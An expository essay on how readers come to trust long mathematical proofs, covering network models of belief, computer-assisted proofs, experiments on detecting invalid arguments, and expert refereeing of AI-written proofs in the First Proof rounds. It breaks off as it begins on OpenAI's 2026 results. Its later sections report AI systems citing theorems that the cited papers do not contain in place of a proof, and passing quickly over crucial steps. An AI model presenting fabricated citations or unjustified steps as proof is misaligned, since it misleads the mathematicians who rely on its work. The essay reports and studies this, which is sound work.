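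The networks also divide into modules, which are groups of claims with many links to each other and few to claims outside. A reader can become sure of one module while still doubting the rest. This may explain why mathematicians distinguish local errors, which they can fix without disturbing the rest of the proof, from global ones. Viteri and DeDeo expect local errors to lie mostly inside dense modules, and global errors at the bottlenecks between them. If they are right, several readers could divide up a proof too long for any one of them, as long as somebody checks the bottlenecks with special care.

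### Whether the jump is evidence of correctness

Viteri and DeDeo ran their model on networks and did not measure anyone's confidence. The best support for it as a description of how people think is that it fits what some mathematicians say about themselves. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Viteri and DeDeo that people who have absorbed a proof don't multiply the chances of an oversight at each step. In his view, they describe what they see from a new vantage point, and may have discarded the steps that took them there.

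If readers do form beliefs this way, the model would explain why they feel nearly certain without showing that their certainty is justified. Its only inputs are the links, the error rates and the reader's starting inclination, so it doesn't account for whether the steps are valid. If two proofs have the same network and one contains a false lemma that the reader hasn't noticed, the model gives the same final belief in both. That belief is then no evidence of which proof is correct (the likelihood ratio is 1). A tightly connected false argument would therefore produce the same jump in belief, unless its falsity somehow changed the inputs.

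Even noticing the false lemma may not help the reader for long. If they disbelieve it but believe most of its neighbours, under the rule they will accept it again the next time they consider it. This protects readers from their own passing mistakes when the proof is correct, but makes them give up a correct doubt when it isn't. In the model, each believed premise adds support even when the reader rejects the other, whereas in deductive logic an argument from two premises loses its force if either one fails.

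The network mostly amplifies the reader's initial opinion, so the direction of the jump depends on that opinion. Because the rule treats belief and disbelief alike, a reader who initially believed each claim with probability 0.25 would usually end up almost certain that the proof was wrong, however good it was. Starting out inclined to believe the claims is sensible with a good journal, but with a source that is usually wrong, it would leave readers almost certain that many bad proofs were correct.

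Backward support can also count the same evidence twice. A consequence gives a reader new reason to believe a lemma if they know the consequence on other grounds, but not if they believe it only because they derived it from that lemma. The model does not distinguish these cases. Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that going back and forth like this would beg the question as a method of argument, but they suggest that it may guide readers to places where the results don't seem to make sense.

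The best argument that dense connections justify more confidence is that a false lemma connected to many other claims has more chances to imply something a reader knows to be false. If readers look for such conflicts and find none, they have evidence that the lemma is true. But this check works only when errors produce visible conflicts, and Kempe's error didn't. The theorem he claimed to have proved is true, so every map people coloured agreed with it, and his argument survived for eleven years.

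Viteri and DeDeo concede that an argument with a logical error may still produce plausible conclusions, and so may lead mathematicians to believe it "incorrectly but explosively". They also suggest that fatal errors might give a proof a different network structure that prevents the jump in confidence. Testing this would require a database of invalid proofs to compare with the valid ones. Researchers could start with withdrawn papers, comparing each with a correct proof of similar length from the same field.

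### Surveyability and the four-colour theorem

A reader who can take in a whole proof at once has less need for the chain formula or the network. In his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein insists that a proof must be surveyable, and that people must be able to reproduce it easily and be certain they have the same proof again. If someone does arithmetic with strokes instead of numerals and adds two rows of a thousand, nobody can see whether the result has 2,000 strokes or 1,999. Counting them shows what one person got on one occasion, as an experiment would, whereas a proof should show what the result has to be. Hume thought that a long sum gives the same kind of assurance as a short one, only less of it, but Wittgenstein held that a calculation nobody can survey is not yet a proof.

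Secco and Pereira, in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, connect these ideas with the four-colour theorem, which Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved in 1976 with the help of a computer. Suppose some map needs five colours, and take the smallest such map. Appel and Haken listed small arrangements of neighbouring regions, called configurations, and showed that this map would have to contain at least one of them. They also showed that if a map that needs five colours contains any of these configurations, a smaller map needs five colours too. This contradicts the choice of the smallest map, so no map needs five colours.

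For the second result, a computer did a separate calculation for each configuration. Cook (2026), in *A 50-year-old computer-assisted proof*, counts 1,834 configurations, while Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, count 1,936 and add that the calculations took thousands of hours. Appel and Haken acknowledged that nobody can check the proof without a computer.

In a 1979 paper, the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. He held that traditional proofs are convincing, surveyable and formalisable. No mathematician had surveyed the crucial calculations in this one. People believed in them because a computer had reported success, and they trusted the report because of their experience with computers and programs, which is empirical evidence. He concluded that mathematicians who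 accepted the theorem had either accepted something less than a proof or extended the concept of proof. Tymoczko also imagined a supercomputer that reports an inconsistency in ordinary arithmetic, with a derivation too long and complex for anyone to understand beyond its general outline, and asked whether mathematicians would have enough faith in computers to accept the result.

Critics replied that by this standard many older proofs also rest on empirical evidence. Someone who multiplies two large numbers on paper relies on ink, eyesight and their past accuracy at such calculations. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, points out that mathematicians already have to trust tens of thousands of pages of other people's work, and asks why they should not also trust some software.

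Software can fail in different ways from people, and this affects how much evidence a repeated check provides. Two mathematicians who do a long calculation by hand will probably make different slips. Running a program again on the same input protects well against a passing hardware fault, but it will repeat any mistake the programmer made. A thousand successful runs of one program may therefore be weaker evidence than a single run of another that somebody wrote independently.

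Cook reports that mathematicians formalised the four colour theorem in Coq in 2005 and that everyone is now satisfied it is true. There is still no proof that a person could read to see why four colours are always enough. People can evidently be nearly certain of the theorem without the insight that usually comes with such certainty.

### Burge on memory and other sources

Tymoczko assumed that relying on a computer makes knowledge empirical. The philosopher Tyler Burge rejects the general principle behind this, that depending on a fallible faculty is enough to make knowledge empirical. Descartes noticed that readers of a long deduction depend on memory for its early links. If that dependence made their knowledge empirical, almost no proof longer than a few lines would give a priori knowledge, meaning knowledge whose justification does not come from experience.

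Burge argues that memory normally preserves a justification without becoming part of it. When a reader on page 30 uses a lemma from page 3, their justification is still the proof on page 3, not an argument that the lemma is probably true because they remember proving it and their memory is usually reliable. Burge says much the same about learning from other people. Malmgren (2006), in a critical discussion, explains that on his view a recipient can inherit an a priori warrant from the source, if all goes well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* notes that he later extended this work to computer-aided proof. Readers have to look at a printout to take it in, but on Burge's account looking may only give them access to a claim, not the justification for it.

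The argument is more convincing for memory than for computers. People can hardly reason without trusting their memory, but they can decide whether to trust a particular program, usually by asking who wrote it and how well it has worked before. Burge can reply that a reader is entitled to trust an apparently rational source until there is some reason for doubt. But there usually is a reason to doubt new software, and removing that doubt takes the sort of evidence Tymoczko had in mind.

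Even if Burge is right about what kind of justification a reader can have, his account doesn't tell us how often the reader will be wrong. A memory that preserves a priori justification can still fail once in a thousand uses, and those failures add up as shown in the table of step errors. Conversely, purely empirical grounds can be extremely reliable. The qualification "if all goes well" covers the cases in which the source made no mistake, but readers want to know how common those cases are.

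### The Kepler conjecture and proofs that nobody reads

In 1611, Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the usual way of stacking oranges, which fills about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that combined a long written argument with extensive computer calculations. Science reported that a team of twelve referees worked on it for four years and gave up. They told the editor they were only "99 percent" certain the proof was correct and could not vouch for the calculations. The journal reviewing the paper published it with a disclaimer that the proof could not be absolutely verified.

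The referees' 99% is hard to interpret. By the chain formula, readers who are 99% sure of a proof with 5,000 steps must have an error rate of about 1 in 500,000 per step. People are unlikely to be that accurate, so the referees' confidence presumably also rested on other things, many of them good reasons, such as how well the parts of the argument fitted together. But mathematicians had also believed the conclusion for centuries, and people are more willing to accept an invalid argument when its conclusion is believable. Testing whether 99% was the right figure would require counting how many proofs turned out to be wrong among a large number that referees were 99% sure of, since a single case can't show this.

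Hales responded by leading a project to formalise the whole proof. According to Yu and Jia, the formal proof has about half a million lines of code for the proof assistant HOL Light and expands into hundreds of millions of basic inference steps. They suggest 1,000 steps an hour as a generous reading speed. At that rate, someone reading 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years for 500 million steps.

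A much larger computer proof, from 2016, showed that the whole numbers cannot be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c². The record of the computer's search takes up about 200 terabytes. Yu and Jia say that checking it takes a modern computing cluster about two days, and that sampling parts of such a proof at random gives readers very little assurance. If a proof of a billion steps has one wrong step, someone who checks a million steps at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it. If they find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about three steps in a million are wrong, so the whole proof could still contain nearly 3,000 errors.

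Yu and Jia also claim that proofs from automated systems often have little discernible structure, whereas mathematicians can usually summarise long human proofs as a hierarchy of lemmas and main ideas, but they do not measure this. Viteri and DeDeo did find structure in their Coq proofs, but mathematicians had guided the construction of those, so they may not be representative of proofs that an AI system finds alone. If Yu and Jia are right, readers of such a proof would rarely come to feel that it must be correct. But an informal proof written by an AI system can have the lemmas, cross-references and summaries that make a long human proof convincing, whether or not its steps are valid. This applies even to a proof as long as the 166-page manuscript on the Navier–Stokes equations that appeared in 2026.

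## How well readers detect invalid proofs written by people

Fluent writing, a believable conclusion or a densely connected argument can make an incorrect proof feel right. To measure how often readers accept incorrect proofs, researchers in mathematics education have shown people short arguments and asked whether each is a valid proof. Several of these researchers used the same arguments, so we can compare students with professional mathematicians.

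### Students and a theorem about multiples of 3

Selden and Selden (2003), in *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, tested eight undergraduates who were taking a course on how to write proofs. The theorem was that if the square of a positive whole number n is a multiple of 3, then so is n. Earlier students had written the four arguments:

- The muddled argument treats odd and even squares separately, for no good reason, and makes several mistakes with symbols, such as using n for two different numbers in one equation.
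- The correct proof supposes that n is not a multiple of 3, so that n is 3k + 1 or 3k + 2. In both cases n² is one more than a multiple of 3.
- The argument with a gap writes n × n = 3x and immediately concludes that 3 divides n.
- The circular argument starts from n = 3m, which is what it is supposed to prove.

On a first reading, five of the eight students accepted the correct proof and three were unsure. The students accepted the invalid arguments in 8 of 24 judgements (33%), so they were about 1.9 times as likely to accept the correct proof as an invalid one (the likelihood ratio). Selden and Selden describe these first judgements as no better than chance, since only 46% of all 32 were right. That is a little harsh, because 28% of the answers were "unsure", and the students were right in 15 of the 23 cases where they gave a definite answer.

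After discussing the arguments with an interviewer and rereading them, all eight students accepted the correct proof, and the false acceptance rate fell to 25%. The interviewer did not tell them which arguments were proofs, but she also taught their course, and her questions kept them checking the arguments. One student first called the circular argument a proof, then rejected it some minutes later after half a minute of silence. Another still accepted it at the end and wrote that it was the easiest of the four for her to understand.

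Alcock and Weber (2005) tested a subtler fault by giving 13 undergraduates an argument that √n grows without limit as n grows, because √n is always smaller than √(n + 1). The conclusion and every earlier line are true, but the last step does not follow, since a sequence can increase forever and stay below a fixed bound, as 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on does. Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, reports that six of the students rejected the argument, but only two of the six had a sound mathematical reason. Counting only verdicts would therefore have given three times the number of students who found the fault. When Alcock and Weber asked directly whether the last line followed from the others, the number who rejected the argument rose to ten, which suggests that most of the students could do the check but did not think to do it unprompted.

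### Mathematicians on the same arguments

Weber asked eight research mathematicians to think aloud as they read the four arguments about multiples of 3 and some harder ones. One of the harder arguments was an invalid proof, which he wrote himself, of the true theorem that there are infinitely many primes of the form 4k + 1, such as 5, 13 and 17. Like Euclid's proof, it multiplies all the primes on a supposedly complete list, but then it adds 4 instead of 1. The result leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The next step, that every such number has a prime factor of the form 4k + 1, is false for 9.

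In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock gave these five arguments and a new one to 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates at Loughborough University. The table shows how many people accepted each of the five shared arguments.

| Argument | 18 undergraduates (Inglis and Alcock) | 12 mathematicians (Inglis and Alcock) | 8 mathematicians (Weber) |
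|---|---|---|---|
| Muddled | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Circular | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| False claim about prime factors | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Correct proof | 11 | 7 | 7 |

The undergraduates accepted the three arguments with clear errors 52% of the time and the correct proof 61% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so their approval was almost no evidence that an argument was valid. The mathematicians judged the same three flawed arguments a total of 60 times and never accepted any of them. This result is the best experimental evidence that an expert's sense of validity tracks correctness.

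Sixty independent judgements without a mistake would suggest a false acceptance rate below about 5%, but the mathematicians all judged the same three errors, each visible on the page. The false claim about prime factors, for example, has its own line, and a reader can refute it by trying 9. Azzouni's account predicts trouble when a familiar way of thinking relies on an unstated assumption, and none of these arguments tests that prediction. The mathematicians' doubtful verdicts were on the strict side, since six of the 20 rejected the correct proof. At least two of those six objected to how the student had presented it.

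### How the mathematicians checked

The mathematicians in Weber's study rarely proved the steps they accepted. Between them they read 225 statements that they could have questioned. They accepted 122 immediately and without comment, and another 77 after some thought. In only 15 of those 77 cases did they work out a proof of the step. More often they gave an informal reason or tried examples. One of them accepted that 3ᵃ + 1 leaves remainder 2 on division by 8 whenever a is even, after trying only a = 2. (The claim is true.)

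Even experts who knew they were checking proofs based most of their acceptances on something like the sense of validity, which was enough to catch every clear error in these arguments. Some of the 122 silent acceptances may have involved reasoning that the mathematicians did not voice or were not aware of.

Inglis and Alcock tracked readers' eye movements instead of relying on what they said. Mathematicians and students took about the same time to read the arguments, but the students spent 55% of it looking at formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians shifted their gaze between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock think the mathematicians were looking for the reason that connects each line to the one before. Most of Alcock and Weber's students made this check only when asked.

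The eye movements did not match what mathematicians say about their own reading. Several of Weber's participants said that they first skim a proof for its structure. At Loughborough, the mathematicians were on average halfway through their reading time when they first looked at the last line. One of them said afterwards that she usually scans a proof before reading it line by line, but her eye movements showed that she had not. The arguments may have been too short to need skimming. Still, a reader's assurance that they checked a proof carefully is weak evidence that they did. The Seldens' students also described thorough, step-by-step checks that they mostly had not done.

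### Missing an error or tolerating it

When mathematicians disagree about whether a proof is valid, some may have missed an error, or they may all have seen the same step and applied different standards to it. Only missed errors count against a reader's ability to detect invalid proofs.

In Weber's interviews, the mathematicians seemed to judge the argument with a gap by different standards. All eight noticed that a well-known theorem would fill the gap, namely that a prime dividing a product must divide one of its factors. They disagreed about whether a student could use the theorem without saying so. Five rejected the argument, two accepted it, and one said it depended on what the course had covered. One who rejected it reasoned that the exercise would be silly if the class already knew the theorem.

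In Inglis and Alcock's experiment, six mathematicians judged the new argument valid and six judged it invalid. The argument concerns the integral of 1/x. The usual formula for integrating powers of x does not cover this case because it would mean dividing by zero. The argument applies the formula to powers close to −1, lets the power approach −1, and finds that the result approaches the logarithm of x. This assumes that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, which is true here but not always. One mathematician who rejected the argument objected that its author had not defined the exponential function or the logarithm, though she was willing to bet that it worked. Those who accepted it seldom explained why, so some may have missed the problems she saw.

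Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a purported proof from undergraduate calculus. The mathematicians disagreed substantially, and applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it. Those who rejected the proof were more confident than those who accepted it, which is reasonable because finding a fault is stronger evidence than failing to find one. When the experimenters showed those who had accepted the proof an objection raised by other mathematicians, most did not change their verdict. This suggests that the mathematicians disagreed because their standards differed rather than because some had missed an error, although people also tend to defend a judgement they have already given.

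Inglis and Alcock suggest another test, in which two mathematicians who disagree about a proof discuss it. If one of them simply missed an error, they should agree quickly. But the less confident one may just give way.

A cleaner design would randomly assign readers to a plain copy of the argument or one with the doubtful step marked, and ask everyone for a first verdict. Suppose 50% accept the plain copy and 30% accept the marked one. Then about 20% of readers accept the argument only because they overlook the step, and 30% accept it even when the step is marked. A third group should get a copy with a sound step marked, in case any mark makes readers suspicious. Adding a similar argument in which the doubtful step is false as well as unjustified would also help distinguish lenient readers who still track correctness, because they accept the gap but reject the false step, from readers who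 accept both.

Disagreement over standards may be less common than these examples suggest. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments counted as proofs. The mathematicians largely agreed about typical proofs but disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, which they regarded as unusual. They also knew that colleagues might not share their view of these two. Readers who agree can still be wrong, however, because those with similar training can overlook the same error.

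### From twenty lines to hundreds of pages

The arguments in the experiments by the Seldens, Weber, and Inglis and Alcock were all at most about twenty lines long, and none of Weber's mathematicians spent more than twenty minutes on one. Any conclusion about long proofs is therefore an extrapolation. Referees might detect errors more reliably than these readers did, because they can spend months on a paper and consult colleagues, or less reliably, because they have far more steps to check and usually expect the paper to be right. Several of Weber's participants said they would take a strange step in a student's proof for a mistake but would work hard to justify the same step in a colleague's.

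In the history of mathematics, experts have had years to study longer and harder proofs, and have still sometimes missed serious errors. This history doesn't show how often, because historians know only about the errors that someone eventually found, and nobody has counted the faulty proofs that referees stopped before publication.

### Kempe's two swaps

Kempe's 1879 argument for the four-colour theorem was only eight pages, so length can't explain why mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. The mistake is in the case where a region has five neighbours, the rest of the map is already coloured, and the neighbours use all four colours. To free a colour for that region, Kempe swapped two colours throughout a connected patch of the map, which never gives two neighbouring regions the same colour.

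In the hardest case, Kempe made two colour swaps, each on a connected patch of regions. Either swap works alone. But the first can recolour regions that kept the second patch from extending further, and the second swap may then bring back the colour Kempe was trying to remove. In 1890 Heawood published a map with 25 regions on which the two swaps fail together. That map can still be coloured with four colours, so it exposed an error in Kempe's proof but did not disprove the theorem. Peter Guthrie Tait's quite different proof of 1880 also lasted 11 years, until Julius Petersen found a flaw in it in 1891.

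Kempe never wrote down the claim that his two swaps do not interfere with each other, so a reader who checked each swap separately would have found nothing wrong. In the experiments, the false statement was printed on its own line, and all 20 mathematicians caught it.

### Voevodsky's account

The best-known modern testimony is a 2014 lecture by Vladimir Voevodsky, who won a Fields Medal in 2002 for work in algebraic geometry. In it, he described errors in his own papers and in others that his field relied on.

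In 1992 and 1993 Vladimir Voevodsky wrote a paper that became part of the foundations of motivic cohomology, a theory that attaches algebraic invariants to geometric objects. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used its results. Voevodsky discovered that a key lemma was false as stated only around 1999, when he lectured on the material while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. He found that a weaker and more complicated lemma was enough for all the applications, and published the corrected argument in 2006. He had used his own paper partly to avoid relying on a 1986 paper by Spencer Bloch, in which Andrei Suslin had found a faulty proof. The repair replaced one paragraph of Bloch's paper with about thirty pages.

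In another case, Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem around 1990 about spaces and higher-dimensional algebra. Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample in 1998 but did not identify the faulty step in their proof. Voevodsky couldn't tell whether the mistake was in the proof or in the counterexample, so he continued to believe the proof was valid for another fifteen years, until 2013.

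Voevodsky's explanation was that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and looks like arguments they know to be correct. If so, many of the mathematicians who relied on his lemma had never tried to judge its proof, and their acceptance is weak evidence of how well they would have judged it. One of Weber's participants said that when he is convinced a result in a paper is true, he does not necessarily read the proof. Three of the eight said that they often read proofs more for insight than to check them.

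### Errors that formalisers have found

People who formalise a proof have to justify every step, whether or not it looks suspicious, so they find errors that ordinary readers had no reason to look for. Many of these errors are small. In 2023, Terence Tao formalised one of his recent papers in Lean and found that an expression he had treated as finite becomes infinite when n = 3 and k = 2, though he repaired the argument easily.

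Some errors found while formalising published proofs are more serious. Sébastien Gouëzel was formalising a 2013 theorem by Vladimir Shchur about how far an approximately shortest path can stray from a shortest one in certain curved spaces when he found a gap in the proof of the main result. The two filled the gap together and published a corrected proof in 2019, along with a machine-checked version. Thomas Hales and his collaborators also published a list of errors in his original proof of the Kepler conjecture while they were formalising it.

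In 2024, Kevin Buzzard described a problem in his project to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Two colleagues had found that an argument from the 1960s was wrong, and crystalline cohomology, a theory geometers had used for decades, depended on its result. Buzzard was confident throughout that the theory would survive because so much successful work had relied on it. Other mathematicians soon pointed to a sound argument elsewhere in the literature.

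Formalisation can also show that a reader was too doubtful. In 2020, Peter Scholze was not completely sure of a proof he had produced with Dustin Clausen, so he asked for a machine check. The team that formalised the proof in Lean found only slight imprecisions.

These projects do not give an error rate for published mathematics, because people tend to formalise theorems that are important and already well trusted. A random sample of published proofs would be better, but it would only show what share of accepted proofs are flawed. To estimate the false acceptance rate, researchers would also need to know how many flawed proofs referees had rejected.

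### Whether surviving theorems vindicate their readers

In such cases the theorem usually survives, as people often point out. Four colours are enough, Voevodsky's weaker lemma was enough for his purposes, and crystalline cohomology still holds. This is a good reason to trust established theorems, but it does not show that readers can judge proofs.

Nearly all the theorems that readers accept can hold up even if the readers never notice an error in a proof. Suppose readers accept 100 proofs, ten of which are flawed, and nine of those ten have true conclusions. Then 99 of the 100 theorems are true. But if those ten were the only flawed proofs the readers saw, their false acceptance rate was 100%.

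Theorems survive bad proofs partly because mathematicians seldom try to prove something they have no other reason to believe. Before Kempe wrote his paper, people had coloured many maps without needing a fifth colour. A result that other mathematicians use for decades also has many chances to produce a contradiction. The false theorem of Kapranov and Voevodsky shows that these checks can fail, and they should be weakest for new and specialised claims that few people have tested. For those claims the proof may be the only evidence, so if it is flawed, there is much less reason to expect the theorem to survive.

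## How experts have judged AI-written research proofs

AI systems now write proofs of new and specialised claims, and mathematicians have started to referee them. The most careful refereeing so far comes from the First Proof project, whose referees judged short answers to problems that a colleague had already solved. OpenAI's releases since August 2026 are harder to judge, because many of the proofs are very long and no human proof exists to compare them with.

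### A first round without grades

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had answered each with a proof of about five pages or less, but kept the answers encrypted until 13 February so that AI systems could not find them online. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the round as an experiment rather than a benchmark. The mathematicians set no grading scheme and invited anyone to try the questions and share the results.

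Some of the answers were nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the models together solved perhaps eight of the ten problems, but says they also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Some incorrect proofs cited a known result as if it were stronger than it is. Others had a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation, where readers could easily miss it.

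OpenAI ran its in-house models on the questions for a week, with some feedback from mathematicians. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the ten solutions had a high chance of being correct. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* that one attempt first seemed likely to be correct, but no longer did after experts and other readers criticised it. This shows that a favourable first impression can be wrong, but one case cannot establish how often this happens, and nobody recorded how many readers had found that proof convincing.

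### Thirty referees and 39 solutions

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the tests themselves and recruited 30 expert referees (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each of the ten new problems had a human proof of at most eight pages. The organisers gave the problems to OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and to three harnesses, which are programs that call AI models many times and check or combine their answers. Each system had 24 hours, no human help and a limit of 12 pages per solution. One harness returned nothing on one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 solutions.

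Two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. They gave most weight to correctness and chose one of four ratings:

- essentially flawless, if their only complaints were about style;
- minor revisions, if any errors were easy to correct;
- major revisions, if a flaw needed significant work;
- reject, if the strategy was not clearly salvageable.

The editors then turned the referees' reports into one verdict per solution.

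| Verdict | ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | Moonshot (UCLA) | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus (Princeton) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Minor revisions | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Major revisions | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reject | 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 |

A solution passed if it received one of the top two ratings. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. The Princeton team reported technical faults that had corrupted its runs, so its results may understate what the system can do.

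A solution could pass without being correct as written. The organisers told referees who were unsure whether an error was minor or major to ask whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without further review. This resembles Avigad's looser version of the standard view, in which a proof that needs a small repair can still be correct. The organisers also told referees not to rate a correct and comprehensible solution lower than "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations.

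A solution could also pass without fully answering the problem. Problem 3 was to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality about weighted coin tosses always holds. ProofCouncil's solution settled every p above 1/3, but below that only some values of the form 1/k and 2/k. The mathematicians who set the problem also had only a partial answer, covering values of p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. All three referees recommended minor revisions because the solution's results were correct and partly new.

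### What the referees agreed about

According to the editors' summaries, the referees gave the same recommendation on 22 of the 39 solutions, and they all found the mathematics correct in another two. They differed on two more. For the remaining 13, the summaries include the verdict and some of the referees' comments, but not each referee's recommendation.

In both recorded disagreements, the referees agreed on whether the solution should pass. One referee rated ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 essentially flawless, and another wanted minor revisions. The referees debated whether to reject ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 8 or ask for major revisions.

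Researchers later evaluated automatic verifiers on a test set of 16 proofs from this batch, all of them solutions on which the referees agreed. The summaries don't show that the referees disagreed about the other 23. The editors passed 17 solutions, but the test set has only three correct proofs, so at least 14 of the passed solutions are either missing from the set or count as incorrect in it. "Agreement" probably meant something stricter than a shared recommendation, such as every referee choosing the top rating or every referee choosing the bottom one. The definition has a large effect on the base rate of correct proofs, which is 44% among all 39 solutions and 19% in the test set.

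Even complete agreement would not show that the referees were accurate. Calculating their false acceptance rate requires evidence, other than the referees' opinion, of which solutions are incorrect. Such evidence exists for some rejected solutions. Two are attempted proofs of a statement that the problem's authors already knew to be false, and the referees found a counterexample to a lemma in another. There is no comparable evidence for the solutions judged correct. That verdict means that two or three experts looked for an error and did not find a serious one.

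Referees who tend to miss the same errors can agree more often and be less reliable as a group. Suppose two referees each accept 20% of the incorrect proofs they read. If their mistakes are independent, they agree on 68% of these proofs and both accept only 4%. If they make the same mistakes, they agree on every proof and both accept 20%. The First Proof referees' mistakes may not have been independent, because they specialised in the same area and met in person for two days. The organisers told them to make their own judgements but let them ask each other for clarification.

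The referees knew that every solution came from an AI system, which may have made them stricter than they would be with a colleague's paper. A future round could include some human solutions in the same anonymous format, along with copies containing a planted error. The organisers could then calculate how often referees accept correct and incorrect proofs, and whether these rates differ between human and AI authors.

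Scores can be much higher when an AI verifier replaces the experts. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* describes Ansatz, a harness that recorded a pass on all ten problems of the second batch. A separate AI verifier had accepted full proofs for nine of them, and the tenth was a partial result. The ten include Problem 4, on which none of the four official systems made substantial progress. Ansatz may have found better proofs, since its results include continued searches, or its verifier may be more lenient than First Proof's referees. The paper warns that its outcomes differ from expert validation.

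### Detail where readers need it least

The referees repeatedly criticized solutions for covering the routine parts of an argument in meticulous detail but passing quickly over the hardest step. Some called that step standard, and others cited a paper that does not contain the result.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 4 is an extreme case. Larry Guth of MIT had set the problem, and the solution cites a theorem from one of his papers that is essentially the statement it was supposed to prove. The rest follows trivially, but the paper contains no such theorem, as all three referees noticed. Someone who trusted the citation would have had no reason to object to any later step.

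The same system's solution to Problem 3 rests on two lemmas, neither of which appears in the sources it cites. The referees pointed out that even a slightly weaker form of the first lemma would imply a version of an open conjecture. The system had therefore given a false citation in place of a proof that is probably very hard.

An error in its solution to Problem 5 would be easier to miss. The problem is to determine whether a certain randomly disturbed heat equation can have more than one stable long-run distribution. The solution needs a technical property, which it calls the "key point", to hold at every starting state, but the result it cites proves this only for almost every starting state. Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would struggle to pinpoint the error.

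Because of this pattern, a detailed proof can seem better justified than it is. Someone who checks steps at random will mostly choose routine ones, find them correct and grow more confident, even if the hardest step has no justification. The First Proof referees could focus on the hardest step because they had a human solution to compare with each AI one. With an open problem, a reader may not know which step should be hardest.

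A proof can be correct even if it treats the harder steps too briefly. All four solutions to Problem 7 passed, though they spent too long on standard facts and left out some of the less standard arguments. Nobody has counted how often correct and incorrect solutions have this weakness, so it is unclear how well it predicts errors.

At least five of the 22 failed solutions are described in their own text as partial results. ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 4, for example, makes real progress but includes a clear statement that it does not prove the main result. Referees could reject such a solution without finding a hidden error. The 22 rejections and requests for major revisions are therefore a weaker test of the referees' skill at finding errors than they would be if every solution had been presented as a complete proof.

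The quality of the writing was also an unreliable guide to correctness. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to Problem 8 was generally lucid, but it had only a vague paragraph where it should have justified the crucial step, and all the referees rejected it. Its solution to Problem 6 was correct and complete, although one referee thought it "not well written" and another complained that the conceptual underpinnings were missing. Moonshot's correct solution to Problem 7 was far too long and repeatedly used the word "admissible" without defining it. Tao's remark that AI answers will always look convincing does not fit these reports well, because specialists found much of the writing awkward, including in solutions whose mathematics they accepted.

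### A penalty for incorrect answers

The third batch, in October 2026, gave AI systems a reason not to submit doubtful proofs, because an incorrect solution could score below zero, worse than no answer (First Proof, 2026). If, for example, a correct answer scores 1, an incorrect one −1 and no answer 0, answering raises a system's expected score only if its chance of being right is more than one half.

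Withholding doubtful proofs could help readers more than a modest gain in mathematical ability would. If a system solves four of ten problems and submits incorrect proofs for the other six, 40% of its submitted proofs are correct. If it withheld five of the incorrect proofs, that share would rise to 80%, though it would solve no more problems. The benefit depends on the system recognising its own failures. At least one entrant, Anthropic's Siege, left some problems unanswered.

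First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that thirty reviewers met on 8 and 9 October to grade anonymous solutions from five systems. They scored correctness, exposition and the attribution of earlier work separately. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Each problem had a correct solution from at least one system. Only one system was built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and all of its submissions contained major errors.

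The separate scores show that a solution can be correct but badly written. About a third of ProofCouncil's ten solutions had a negative average score for exposition, but at most one of the ten was incorrect, so at least two of the badly written ones were correct. Citations had improved since June, but the reviewers judged them adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's.

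The organisers chose problems that mathematicians had already solved in 12 pages or less, so ProofCouncil's nine out of ten is not a base rate for AI proofs in general. A system that does well on those problems may fail much more often on long-standing open ones, and its errors might be harder to notice because there would be no human solution to compare its proofs with.

### Eighteen reports on ten results

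On 1 August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on well-known open problems in areas such as geometry, coding theory and quantum information. An internal model found the arguments, people prepared the manuscripts with its help, and the model then wrote formal versions in Lean. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that none of the ten had been peer reviewed at the time.

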